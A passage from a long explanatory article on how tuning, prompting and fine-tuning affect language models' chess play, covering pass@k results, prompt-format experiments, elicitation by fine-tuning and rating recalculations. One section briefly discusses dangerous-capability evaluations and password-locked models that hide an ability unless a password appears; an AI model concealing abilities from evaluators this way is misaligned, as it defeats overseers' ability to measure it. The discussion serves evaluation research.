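| 3 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The tuned model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at three attempts and solves both tasks almost every time with 100 attempts. A user who gets one answer would prefer the tuned model, but the bottom row is more useful for seeing what the model lost in tuning.

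To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. With one correct answer among ten samples, pass@5 is 0.5.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only use them more often?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in models trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier. For maths, they used models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning or preference tuning in between. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts. One of their experiments tested a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, at several points in its training:

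| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the harder test, Omni-MATH, training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, a different trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions improved the results at every number of attempts.

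The crossing is less universal than their summary suggests. On MATH500, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. The losses became clearer with longer training.

Lucky guesses are another problem, since a wrong method can produce the right number in one of 256 attempts. They checked the working on some of the hardest problems by hand and judged that the base model had found at least one valid solution to most of them. This check may have been lenient. One of the two base model solutions they print as correct uses the right formula but reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out. The base model also did better over many attempts at programming, and those results are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

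Several later papers argue that reinforcement learning can do more than this. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that much longer training finds strategies that the base model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) improved both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving models a teacher's help on problems at or beyond their limits and then applying reinforcement learning. This result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a stronger model can teach new solutions.

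*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a more direct challenge. It followed problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts and found that ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable. Over time, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones.

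A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate were 0.1%, it would have a 77% chance of failing every time. Some of these problems would therefore look newly solvable if the same base model were tested again. A second experiment avoids this objection. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, its total pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

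*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. If training samples eight answers to a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that none is correct. The model can then settle on a common wrong approach before a correct answer has earned any reward. Losses are less likely on problems that the base model always solves, and impossible on problems that it never solves.

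In late 2026 the dispute is mostly about how far reinforcement learning can go with longer or better-targeted training. Researchers disagree less about ordinary training, which mainly makes existing solutions more frequent and can eliminate rare ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view, finding that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model produced but not how the model internally represented errors in arithmetic.

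### Where chess fits

Tuning usually improves the abilities it rewards, such as following requests, writing pleasant prose and, when training uses a verifier, solving maths and coding problems on the first attempt. Skills it doesn't target can get worse, as translation and reading comprehension did in InstructGPT and reasoning did after safety training. GPT-4's exam knowledge stayed about the same after tuning. In most of these comparisons, tuning reduced randomness, calibration and the range of answers, but a different prompt often restores some of the lost variety or calibration.

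Less variety by itself shouldn't hurt a model's chess much, and it might even help. In Acher's tests, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played worse when he made its choices more random. Less variety becomes a problem if the model's most probable move is a bad one, or if the good move is so rare that the tuned model no longer plays it.

If tuning damages chess ability, it more plausibly does so the way it damages translation, because raters probably see little of either and both need exact output. The InstructGPT results suggest that such a loss can be substantial, but that developers can prevent most of it by continuing to train on pretraining text. How much chess ability a model loses may therefore depend on how it was tuned, so one company's chat model is weak evidence about another's.

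## Prompting experiments: how much chess returns without retraining

Models differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show which difference affects their chess. Prompting experiments keep a single model's weights fixed and change only the text it receives. If the model plays terribly with one prompt and decently with another, the ability to play decently was probably already in its weights.

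A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model can't play chess, because another prompt might work. Slatton's elaborate prompts for GPT-4 failed, but Acher got it to play at a rating of about 1300 with a prompt that contained little more than the game's moves.

Successes also need careful interpretation, because the prompt may supply information the model would otherwise have to work out. In the extreme case, a user could paste in an engine's best move and the model would play brilliantly by copying it. Less extreme prompts can give the position of the pieces or a list of legal moves. A prompt can also get the model to write more before it moves, which gives it more computation for choosing the move, since a transformer does a roughly fixed amount per token. If neither the added information nor the extra computation explains an improvement, the prompt has probably led the model to use a skill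 it already had, for example by making the request look more like the game records in the training data.

### Examples and repetition

*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises a second set of experiments, which dynomight published a week after the test of 13 models. With enough work on the prompt, the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most effective changes were to include three examples of an input with the expected answer, and to have the model repeat all the previous moves before adding its own, which dynomight called "regurgitation".

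Three example moves are far too few to teach GPT-4o chess. They could only have shown it what kind of answer to give, so its ability to play must have come from its weights.

Repeating the moves probably helps because it rebuilds a game record inside the chat, even though it adds no new information. Normally the moves are in the user's message, and markers separate that message from the assistant's reply. If the model first writes "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." in its reply, the text just before its new move looks the same as in a completion prompt.

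They do give the model more computation, though, and Willison describes the trick as a way for it to reconstruct the board. Having the model repeat the moves in ordinary words could separate the two effects, because that would take at least as many tokens but look much less like a game record.

A little evidence suggests that having the model write extra text isn't enough by itself to improve its play. In the comments on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the post's author describes a game in which GPT-3.5 had to keep an updated FEN of the position. It made mistakes in the FEN from the start, played its first illegal move on move 7 and played many more from about move 13. With only the game record, it usually played legal moves until somewhere between moves 20 and 30. This was one game with an older model, and the wrong FENs may have misled it.

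dynomight found that listing the legal moves in the prompt made play worse. In the earlier test, the open models also played much worse if the game record ended with a space. Many models treat a space and the word after it as one token, so a separate space token rarely comes before a move in their training data.

GPT-4o's recovery is good evidence that chat tuning hadn't removed most of its chess ability. Tuning may still have done some damage, because dynomight compared GPT-4o with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, not with GPT-4o's own base model. If that base model was much stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, even the best prompts left a lot of strength unrecovered.

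### The "magic prompt" of 2023

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already reported a similar effect in 2023. It used a "magic prompt", taken from a Hacker News comment, that cast ChatGPT as a grandmaster playing Black and asked for only the next move. Before every move, the author sent the complete game record instead of just the latest move. For comparison, the author also played some games in an ordinary conversational style.

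| Model | Prompt | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Magic | The author, playing oddly on purpose | Won by checkmate on move 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | Magic | Stockfish level 1 (about 850) | Won by checkmate on move 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | Magic | Stockfish level 2 (about 950) | Illegal move on move 33, when far ahead |
| GPT-3.5 | Magic | Stockfish level 3 (about 1050) | Illegal move on move 20, with material even |
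| GPT-3.5 | Conversational | The author, playing an unusual opening | No legal move by move 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Conversational | Stockfish level 1 | No legal move by move 14 |
| GPT-4 | Magic | The author | Won by checkmate on move 22 |
| GPT-4 | Conversational | The author | Won by checkmate on move 24 |

These are all of the author's main games with GPT-3.5 but only some of those with GPT-4. They are enough to show that GPT-3.5 knew the rules much better than its conversational games suggested. The unusual openings make it unlikely that the model was replaying games from memory. GPT-4 depended less on the prompt, although in the conversational game it didn't recognise that it had given checkmate.

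The magic prompt changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the games which change mattered. The author guessed that it was the full game record, because that resembles the records in the training data, which are rarely split between two speakers. dynomight's later success with repetition supports this guess.

Even with the magic prompt, GPT-3.5 broke down in longer games. In the game against level 2, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen, and asking again didn't help. The same thing happened when the author started a new chat with the prompt and the whole game so far, so the problem wasn't simply that the instructions were too far back in the conversation.

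The author later added a correction that the post understates ChatGPT's chess, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at a level of 1800 to 2000 with the right prompt. This shows that OpenAI had a much stronger model than the chat models in the post, but it doesn't show that a better prompt would have brought those models up to the same level.

The author also tried Claude and Llama 2 13B, and neither could play legal chess with or without the magic prompt. They may have needed a different prompt or never learned chess.

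### Legal moves and good moves

Prompts can change how often a model makes illegal moves without much changing its legal ones. Adam Karvonen, who wrote a program for testing language models at chess, found that many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. With a prompt that prevented illegal moves, GPT-4 would have avoided some of those losses even if its other moves had stayed the same.

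*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* measured the effects of prompting and fine-tuning separately. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model, with a range of prompts before any fine-tuning. The positions came from random points in about 6,000 human games, 500 games between versions of Stockfish and 300 games by OpenAI's models. Stockfish measured how much each legal move worsened the position compared with Stockfish's own choice.

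About 5% of moves were illegal with the best chat prompts, and a little over 25% with the worst prompt that still reliably produced chess moves. When the instruct model continued a PGN record, its error rate was only about 0.25% as Black and 0.1% as White.

The models' legal moves were much closer in quality. With the best prompts, the chat model's average loss per move was too close to the instruct model's to distinguish them with confidence. This comparison may make the chat model look better than it is, because it leaves out every position in which any model made an illegal move. The remaining positions are mostly easy ones, in which all the models play well.

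Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Illegal moves became much rarer when the request for a move without commentary was repeated at the end of the user's message. Adding examples of the output format made illegal moves much more common, which seems to contradict dynomight's result, but the two sets of examples were very different. dynomight's paired an input with an answer, while these were three isolated moves, "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#". The last isn't correct notation, since the letter that identifies which rook moves should come after the R.

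Sending the moves one at a time, as alternating user and assistant messages, produced more illegal moves and worse legal ones than sending the whole record in one block. Acher also sent GPT-4 each move separately, so this format, rather than tuning, probably caused some of GPT-4's 372-point deficit against the instruct model. The format may have affected GPT-4 less than gpt-3.5-turbo, though, as the magic prompt did.

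### Does it help to ask for a strong player?

Many chess prompts mention grandmasters or high ratings. The reasoning is that a model trained to predict human games learns to imitate weak players as well as strong ones. If it can't tell which kind of player it is imitating, its prediction is a mixture:

P(move) = P(strong) · P(move | strong) + P(weak) · P(move | weak)

Suppose half of all players are strong, and that in some position strong players find the best move 60% of the time and weak players 20%. Suppose also that the player made a blunder earlier in the game that is ten times as common among weak players.

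| What the record contains | Probability that the player is strong | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 50% | 40% |
| A header that makes a strong player 90% likely | 90% | 56% |
| The earlier blunder, no header | 9% | 24% |
| The header and the blunder | 47% | 39% |

A good predictor would therefore play worse after a blunder, because the blunder is evidence that the player is weak. A header with a high rating should partly offset this.

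Headers seem to matter less than this suggests, since Acher tested Carlini's guess and found almost no effect on the instruct model. One plausible reason is that a model that always plays its most probable move will play the best move even at a probability of 24%, as long as no bad move is more probable. Another is that if the training games all came from fairly strong players, as they did for GPT-4, they contain little weak play for the model to imitate.

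Commenters on LessWrong disagree about whether any of this applies to tuned models. One side expects a model trained with RLHF to try to win whether or not the prompt mentions strong players, because tuning has taught it to do what the user wants. The other side doubts that tuning changes a model's chess much, since chess is unimportant to developers and the tuning data probably contains few games. If so, a tuned model would still imitate players, and the prompt could still affect which ones.

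Telling tuned models how well to play has had little effect. In the tests of gpt-3.5-turbo, removing the line that asked for play at a 2000 level made very little difference. Saplin found the same when he told one side that it was a "beginner chess player". His result is weak evidence, because models without reasoning training rarely won or lost by checkmate in his tests, so he could easily have missed a difference in strength.

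The moves already played may matter more than the label. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo did much better when continuing games between players rated at least 1800 on Lichess than when continuing games between players rated below 1400. The tuned model may still be imitating the players, or it may be struggling with the stranger positions that weak players reach, since Pleiss and colleagues found that models play worse in unfamiliar positions.

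### Boards, histories and lists of legal moves

Kolasani and colleagues varied the information given to two reasoning models in LLM CHESS, with both models at low effort. Each score is the percentage of available points the model won in 30 games against the random mover.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (diagram with Unicode chess symbols, on request) | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Diagram with ordinary letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
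| FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Previous moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |

With so few games, differences of less than about ten points could easily be noise.

The board format made no real difference to Grok 3 Mini but a large one to o4-mini. Replacing the chess symbols with ordinary letters raised o4-mini's score by 15 points, although both diagrams show the same position. FEN raised it a little further, perhaps because it also gives castling and en passant rights. But FEN isn't better for every model. One commenter on *A chess game against GPT-4*, who ran hundreds of games against Stockfish, found that PGN worked better than FEN or both together, as it had for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. o4-mini may depend less than those older models on having seen a format often,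 because it can use its long reasoning to decode the FEN.

When the prompt included the previous moves, o4-mini blundered on 1.6% of its turns instead of 11.2%, and Grok 3 Mini on 3.5% instead of 9.1%. A conventional engine would gain almost nothing from the move history, so the improvement suggests that the models were using what they had learned from game records. The history might also have helped them continue a plan. It hardly changed o4-mini's score, probably because an opponent that moves at random seldom punishes a blunder.

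Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 27 points and o4-mini's by 8, compared with the other games that used FEN. The main text of the paper reports that o4-mini improved without the list, but it compares the result with the standard set-up, which used the Unicode diagram, so the improvement came from the switch to FEN.

A list of legal moves helps a model only if it can't reliably work them out from the rules and the position, so any gain from the list isn't evidence of a hidden ability to find legal moves. Models don't always use the list well, either, as Claude Opus's illegal moves on ChessBench suggest. The commenter who ran hundreds of games gave the model a list of all legal moves after a first illegal attempt, which raised the share of games it finished from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 10. If the games lasted 40 moves, the chance of a forfeit on each move fell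 only from about 9% to 6%. Each remaining forfeit happened after the model failed to copy a legal move from the list.

A list of legal moves can also make a model's play legal without making it good. In LLM CHESS, GPT-4 could ask for the legal moves, and it never lost through an invalid action in 33 games against the random mover. But it won none of those games, drawing 30 at the move limit and losing three by checkmate. In Acher's games, GPT-4 saw the moves of the game but no list, and it beat a random mover in nearly all the games that had no illegal moves. Leaving out the games with illegal moves favours Acher's format, but it can't explain such a large difference in wins.

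This is probably the clearest sign of how much a prompt's format can hide a model's ability. The LLM CHESS prompt gave GPT-4 access to more information about the position and the rules, yet GPT-4 played far worse with it than with Acher's prompt. It wrote only about eight tokens per move in LLM CHESS, so it wasn't reasoning in text before it moved. Acher's prompt probably worked better because its sequence of moves drew on what GPT-4 had learned from game records. This may also be why a list of legal moves made GPT-4o play worse in dynomight's experiments, since the list interrupts the game record and consists mostly of bad moves.

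Some reasoning models had the opposite problem. They played decent chess but formatted their answers badly. Kolasani and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1 with two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, which proposed answers to a GPT-4.1 model that wrote the final one. The combination scored 62.9% against the random mover, compared with 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. With both combinations, every game reached a normal end. GPT-4.1-mini won no games when it filled all the roles, so the wins probably depended on the reasoning models.

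Hobbyists now build many of these aids into their software. *A Harness for LLM Chess* (2026) argues that language models play badly mostly because they have to reconstruct the board from a conversation. The program it describes gives each model the current board, its own earlier reasoning and another try after an illegal move. That should help, but the developer still sometimes checks the logs to confirm that a model received the board. Because the program adds all these aids at once, its games can't show whether a model that plays better has recovered a stored skill, received information it lacked or had more room to compute.

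## Fine-tuning experiments: bringing chess back or teaching it anew

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can improve the model's chess in ways that no prompt can. This also makes the results harder to interpret, because when a chat model plays well after training on chess, the training may have either uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one.

The type of training alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning brought back an ability or taught a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised training can give a model behaviour it would never have produced before, if the examples are good enough. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent, especially if the developer penalises drift from the starting model.

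### Telling uncovering from teaching

The amount of training data is the most obvious clue to whether fine-tuning brought chess skill back or taught it anew. In a position with 32 legal moves, naming the best one conveys at most five bits of information, so 1,000 such positions convey at most 5,000 bits. If that were enough to turn a beginner into a club player, nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already.

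Accuracy before and after training can't show this, because a hidden skill and a missing one can look the same at the start and at the end. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs along the way. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so surprising answers cost more. Their measure is

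EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, n is the number of training answers, and L is the average cost of a new answer once training has finished.

Suppose two models are each trained on 10,000 moves, and the loss of each falls from 6 to 2 bits per move. The first improves steadily over the first 100 moves and then stays at 2 bits. During those 100 moves its loss averages 2 bits above its final level, so it absorbs about 200 bits in total. The second improves steadily over all 10,000 moves and absorbs about 20,000 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, and the second had to learn it.

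Part of a fast early gain may come only from the model learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as a separate effect. A chat model might need a few hundred examples just to learn to reply "Nf3" without commentary.

A second clue is whether the improvement transfers to parts of the game that the model wasn't trained on. For example, a researcher could train the model only on openings and then test it on endgames. Better endgame play would suggest that the training had uncovered a general skill, since a model can learn little about endgames from openings. None of the experiments below includes the ideal control, a similar model that never knew chess, but several start with models that play very badly, which gives a rough idea of how much training is needed to teach a model chess.

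### One block of moves or a conversation

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) is the most direct attempt to recover a chat model's chess ability by fine-tuning. It is the forum study of gpt-3.5-turbo prompts described above under an earlier title.

The fine-tuning experiments compared two formats that contain the same information. The block format put the whole game so far in one user message, while the alternating format used a separate message for every move. One variant of the alternating format spelled the moves out, as in "pawn to e4".

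The author fine-tuned a separate copy of gpt-3.5-turbo for each prompt, using best-of-N fine-tuning. In this method, the model proposes several moves for a position, and the trainer keeps the best one as a training example. The tests used the same three sets of games as the prompting experiments, always from the third turn or later and at temperature 1.

Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between prompts that used the same format but different wording, but the gap between the two formats remained. The models trained on alternating messages still made clearly more illegal moves, and their legal moves seemed somewhat worse. No fine-tuned model played legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did without fine-tuning.

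The author also measured how often the models chose the same move. The five models trained on the block format agreed with each other most, so they had probably come to play similarly. The models trained on alternating messages agreed with these five less often than the block-format models had before any fine-tuning, so training in the worse format had apparently not led to the same way of playing.

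Best-of-N training is a fairly good test of whether fine-tuning can uncover an existing ability, because the model learns from moves it already proposes. The training probably didn't fail for lack of legal moves. With the worst prompt, 25% of proposed moves are illegal. If the trainer draws eight moves per position and errors are independent, the chance that all eight are illegal is about 0.0015%. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, but the model would still propose at least one legal move in most positions.

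The result also doesn't show whether chat tuning damaged the model. The study suggests that either the chat format or the chat tuning caused its weaker play, but gpt-3.5-turbo may also have been a weaker chess model from the start, or the fine-tuning may have been too light. Fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on the same positions would have helped show how much of the remaining gap came from the model.

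Before fine-tuning, the chat model did better when continuing stronger players' games. If it was imitating the weaker players, training on the best moves should have reduced this difference. Repeating the comparison after training would show whether it did.

### Does performance in one format limit performance in another?

The study's main argument is about how companies test models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator picks a reasonable prompt, collects good examples in that format and fine-tunes the model on them. If the model still does badly, the evaluator may conclude that nobody else could get much better results from it at a similar cost.

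This conclusion assumes that the model has an internal chess procedure and that fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to it. Making that connection should be far easier than improving the procedure, so every sensible format should quickly reach about the same level and then stop improving. But in the study, the two formats stopped at different levels, so an evaluator who had tried only alternating messages would have underestimated the model.

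That counterexample is valid but limited, because evaluators can try several formats, and a plain list of moves is an obvious choice for chess. The study's author accepts this and worries more about unfamiliar tasks, where nobody knows the best format.

Commenters also doubted that the fine-tuning was strong enough. One asked how many examples the author had used, how many moves the model had proposed per position, and whether each format had more than one training run. He suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted only a small set of added weights. In experiments with password-locked models, he had seen fine-tuning fail because of too few passes through the data or a poor learning rate. These models, introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. He also thought the original title claimed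 too much, and the current one is narrower.

Some independent evidence supports the claim that format matters even after training. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* trained models from the Qwen and Llama families to choose moves. The models performed much worse when they had to write moves as coordinates (g1f3) than in ordinary chess notation (Nf3). But giving them the position as FEN, PGN or both made almost no difference.

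A later experiment by the same researcher as the format study showed a similar effect outside chess. He trained GPT-4o-mini on 256 tweets to label them as positive or negative, using different pairs of labels and without explaining the task. With every pair, the trained models could also do the task in French. Only models trained with natural labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative", ever followed an instruction to give the opposite answer. Models trained with "Horizontal" and "Vertical" never did.

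The author expects format to matter little when the dataset is good enough to teach the task to an untrained network. This seems right, and it narrows the claim considerably. A poor result from light fine-tuning in one format is weak evidence that an ability is absent, much weaker than a poor result after training on a very large amount of chess would be.

### Reinforcement learning with an engine as judge

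The Qwen and Llama experiments tested whether reinforcement learning could make small general models good at chess. The researchers trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt included the FEN, a list of legal moves, a brief explanation of how the pieces move, and an instruction to reason before answering.

The experiments tested two rewards. The simple one gave a point for the correct move and nothing for any other. The graded one used a separate chess network to estimate the probability of winning after the move, so a decent second choice still received some reward. That network has 270 million parameters and solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles by itself. In both cases, the models also received small rewards for using the right format and writing in English.

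The graded reward generally worked better. With the simple reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama learned nothing useful, probably because they found the correct move too rarely. With the graded reward, the models did better than copies trained directly on the correct moves, but they all levelled off at about 25 to 30% accuracy on the 10,000 test puzzles. The researchers estimate that human experts would score 60 to 80%.

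A model solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution, so a success rate of 27% on a two-move puzzle corresponds to about 52% per move. The models were therefore choosing many correct moves, though they were given a list of the legal ones. Without the list, they learned nothing meaningful.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the models to reason about chess before the reinforcement learning, using about 1,000 worked examples written by o3. The models wrote much fuller analyses, but their performance levelled off at about the same point as before, and Llama did worse.

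The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining for reinforcement learning to build on. They gave the models two simple tests without any chess training. In the first, a model received a position and one to five moves, and had to write the resulting position in FEN. All six models, three base and three instruction-tuned, scored 0.0%. In the second, they had to choose the better of two moves:

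| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 52.4% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the instruct models had almost no useful knowledge for this task. The base models scored too low for lack of knowledge alone to explain it. Base Llama's 12.7% almost certainly means that it often failed to give a usable answer. The researchers assume that the base and instruct versions have the same chess knowledge.

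The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B also did better than the base version during reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of what the 2023 theory predicts, but it is only weak evidence against the theory because these models had so little chess ability to lose.

The researchers' explanation for the plateau is plausible, but the FEN test is strict, since one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. The training was also short, at 150 steps and about 14 hours on four GPUs, and longer training might have raised the plateau. Experiments that gave similar models more chess material help distinguish a lack of knowledge from a limit on what small models can learn.

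### Training Qwen3-8B on games and chess discussions

*ChessArena* tested a longer training process on Qwen3-8B, a tuned model that was among the weakest in its rankings. The first stage trained the model on conversations about chess rules and tactics. The second used reasoning and moves from games that language models had played in ChessArena, filtered for good moves. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, giving 0.6 points for one of Stockfish's top three moves, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.1 for the right format.

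| | Qwen3-8B | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, with legal moves listed | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Chooses a top-three move, with legal moves listed | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Plays a legal move, without the list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Identifies the piece on a square | 36.0% | 70.5% | 79.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B chose good moves slightly less often than a random mover (14.8%), and its rating was also lower than the random mover's 1524. The finished model, Qwen3-8B-Chess, had the highest rating of any model without built-in reasoning, but its rating was only 1472 when it wasn't given the list of legal moves. It lost nine of the 16 games played without the list because it failed to produce a legal move, and won the other seven because its opponents failed to. The researchers think the trained model may still rely on memorisation.

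Most of this looks like teaching chess anew. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the model's legal-move rate without the list was six percentage points lower after supervised training, and the model couldn't produce usable answers for reinforcement learning. The general chess text in that stage had evidently supplied something that Qwen3-8B lacked.

Results from a second model support this reading. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a programming model, played legal moves only 4.5% of the time without the list. The same training recipe raised this to 85.1%, almost as high as Qwen3-8B-Chess's rate, even though Seed-Coder started lower. Both models probably got most of their knowledge of legal moves from the training, but Qwen remained clearly better at finding strong moves.

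ChessArena also tested a graded reward based on each move's rank among the legal moves, but the resulting model chose a top-three move only 12.7% of the time when given the list of legal moves. Graded rewards succeeded in the earlier Qwen and Llama experiments. The results may differ because ChessArena used only 10,000 training samples for its graded reward and compared it with a reward that already gave partial credit for legal moves. In both projects, rewarding only the best moves was a poor way to train a weak player.

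Chess training also changed the model's scores on tasks that have nothing to do with chess:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Chess |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| DROP (questions about passages) | 85.2 | 83.6 |

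Only the gain in logic is large. Maths training without chess raised the ZebraLogic score to just 28.0, while maths training after the supervised chess stages raised it to 42.4, so the chess material seems to have helped. The researchers also report a gain on LiveCodeBench, but only in other versions of the model, including one with just the supervised training. The losses are all under two points, so learning chess did little harm to this model's other skills. This is some evidence that narrow training doesn't have to erase unrelated skills.

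### Billions of tokens of chess

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, took the opposite approach and trained a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, on a large chess dataset. The dataset has more than 20 billion tokens and pairs positions in FEN with the best move found by Stockfish. They called the resulting model ChessLLM.

After training on 0.5 billion tokens, ChessLLM chose a legal move in 99.11% of test positions that resembled its training data. After 2.75 billion, it matched Stockfish's best move 40.11% of the time. In full games, more than 90% of its first attempts at a move were legal. By contrast, the models trained on 19,200 positions without a list of legal moves learned nothing. A general model with three billion parameters can learn to play legal chess from FEN, but it may need millions of positions.

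The paper gives ChessLLM a rating of 1788 when it can sample up to ten times per move. It plays the first legal move it finds, so the extra samples prevent forfeits but don't let it pick the best of ten moves. (The paper's pass@1 likewise measures whether the first attempt is legal, not whether it is the best move.)

The rating appears much too high. ChessLLM played 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels. The last column shows the result of applying the usual Elo formula to the midpoint of each level's rating range.

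| Stockfish's rating | ChessLLM's wins, losses and draws | Published rating | Recalculated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350 to 1440 | 61, 29, 10 | 1632 | 1510 |
| 1450 to 1560 | 56, 37, 7 | 1753 | 1570 |
| 1570 to 1720 | 30, 69, 1 | 1788 | 1500 |

ChessLLM's published rating of 1788 comes from the match it lost badly. A score of 30.5% implies a rating about 143 points below the opponent's, but 1788 is 143 points above the middle of the opponent's range. A rating between 1500 and 1570 fits all three matches better, at least on this version of Stockfish's scale.

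Even at the lower rating, ChessLLM is a useful reference point for how much training it takes to teach a model chess. It suggests that the Qwen and Llama models play poorly more because they lack chess knowledge than because of their size. It also supports the idea that enough data can overcome a bad format, since FEN worked poorly for older general models. If training on a few thousand games brought a chat model up to this level, that would be good evidence of a hidden ability.

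### Connecting a language model to a chess network

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues built in October 2026, plays much better than any of these models, but most of its chess ability comes from a network outside the language model. The system connects SmolLM3-3B, a general model with little or no chess training, to a 240-million-parameter network from the chess engine Leela. This network, called the encoder, takes the position as input and plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching through future moves. New layers pass the encoder's internal activity to SmolLM3.

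At first SmolLM3 can't interpret this activity, so Bhaskar and colleagues trained the new layers on questions about chess positions, without changing the weights of either original network. The first questions covered where the pieces were and which moves were legal, and later ones covered the position after up to eight further moves. By the end, the system correctly answered 96% of even the hardest type of question. The researchers then taught it to recommend a move and give reasons by training it on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol.

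The system improved further over seven rounds of training. In each round, it analysed a position and the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model combined the three later analyses into a better explanation of the original position. Stockfish filtered out explanations that led to worse moves, and the system trained on the rest, about 150,000 to 285,000 examples per round.

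Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, passing through 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434 and 2559. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±240 points for the first and ±160 for the last. The overall gain is clearly real, but the drop from 2539 to 2434 could easily be noise. The starting rating of 1782 isn't comparable with Qwen3-8B-Chess's 1776 because the scales differ. Maia-1100, which plays at about 1600 on Lichess, is rated 2220 in ChessArena.

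To find out where the skill came from, Bhaskar and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it before the seven rounds. The last column shows how often the system avoided a serious mistake on the first move of a puzzle.

| Version | Rating | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Board described in words, no Leela encoder | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela encoder, no training on chess questions | 514 | 1.3% |

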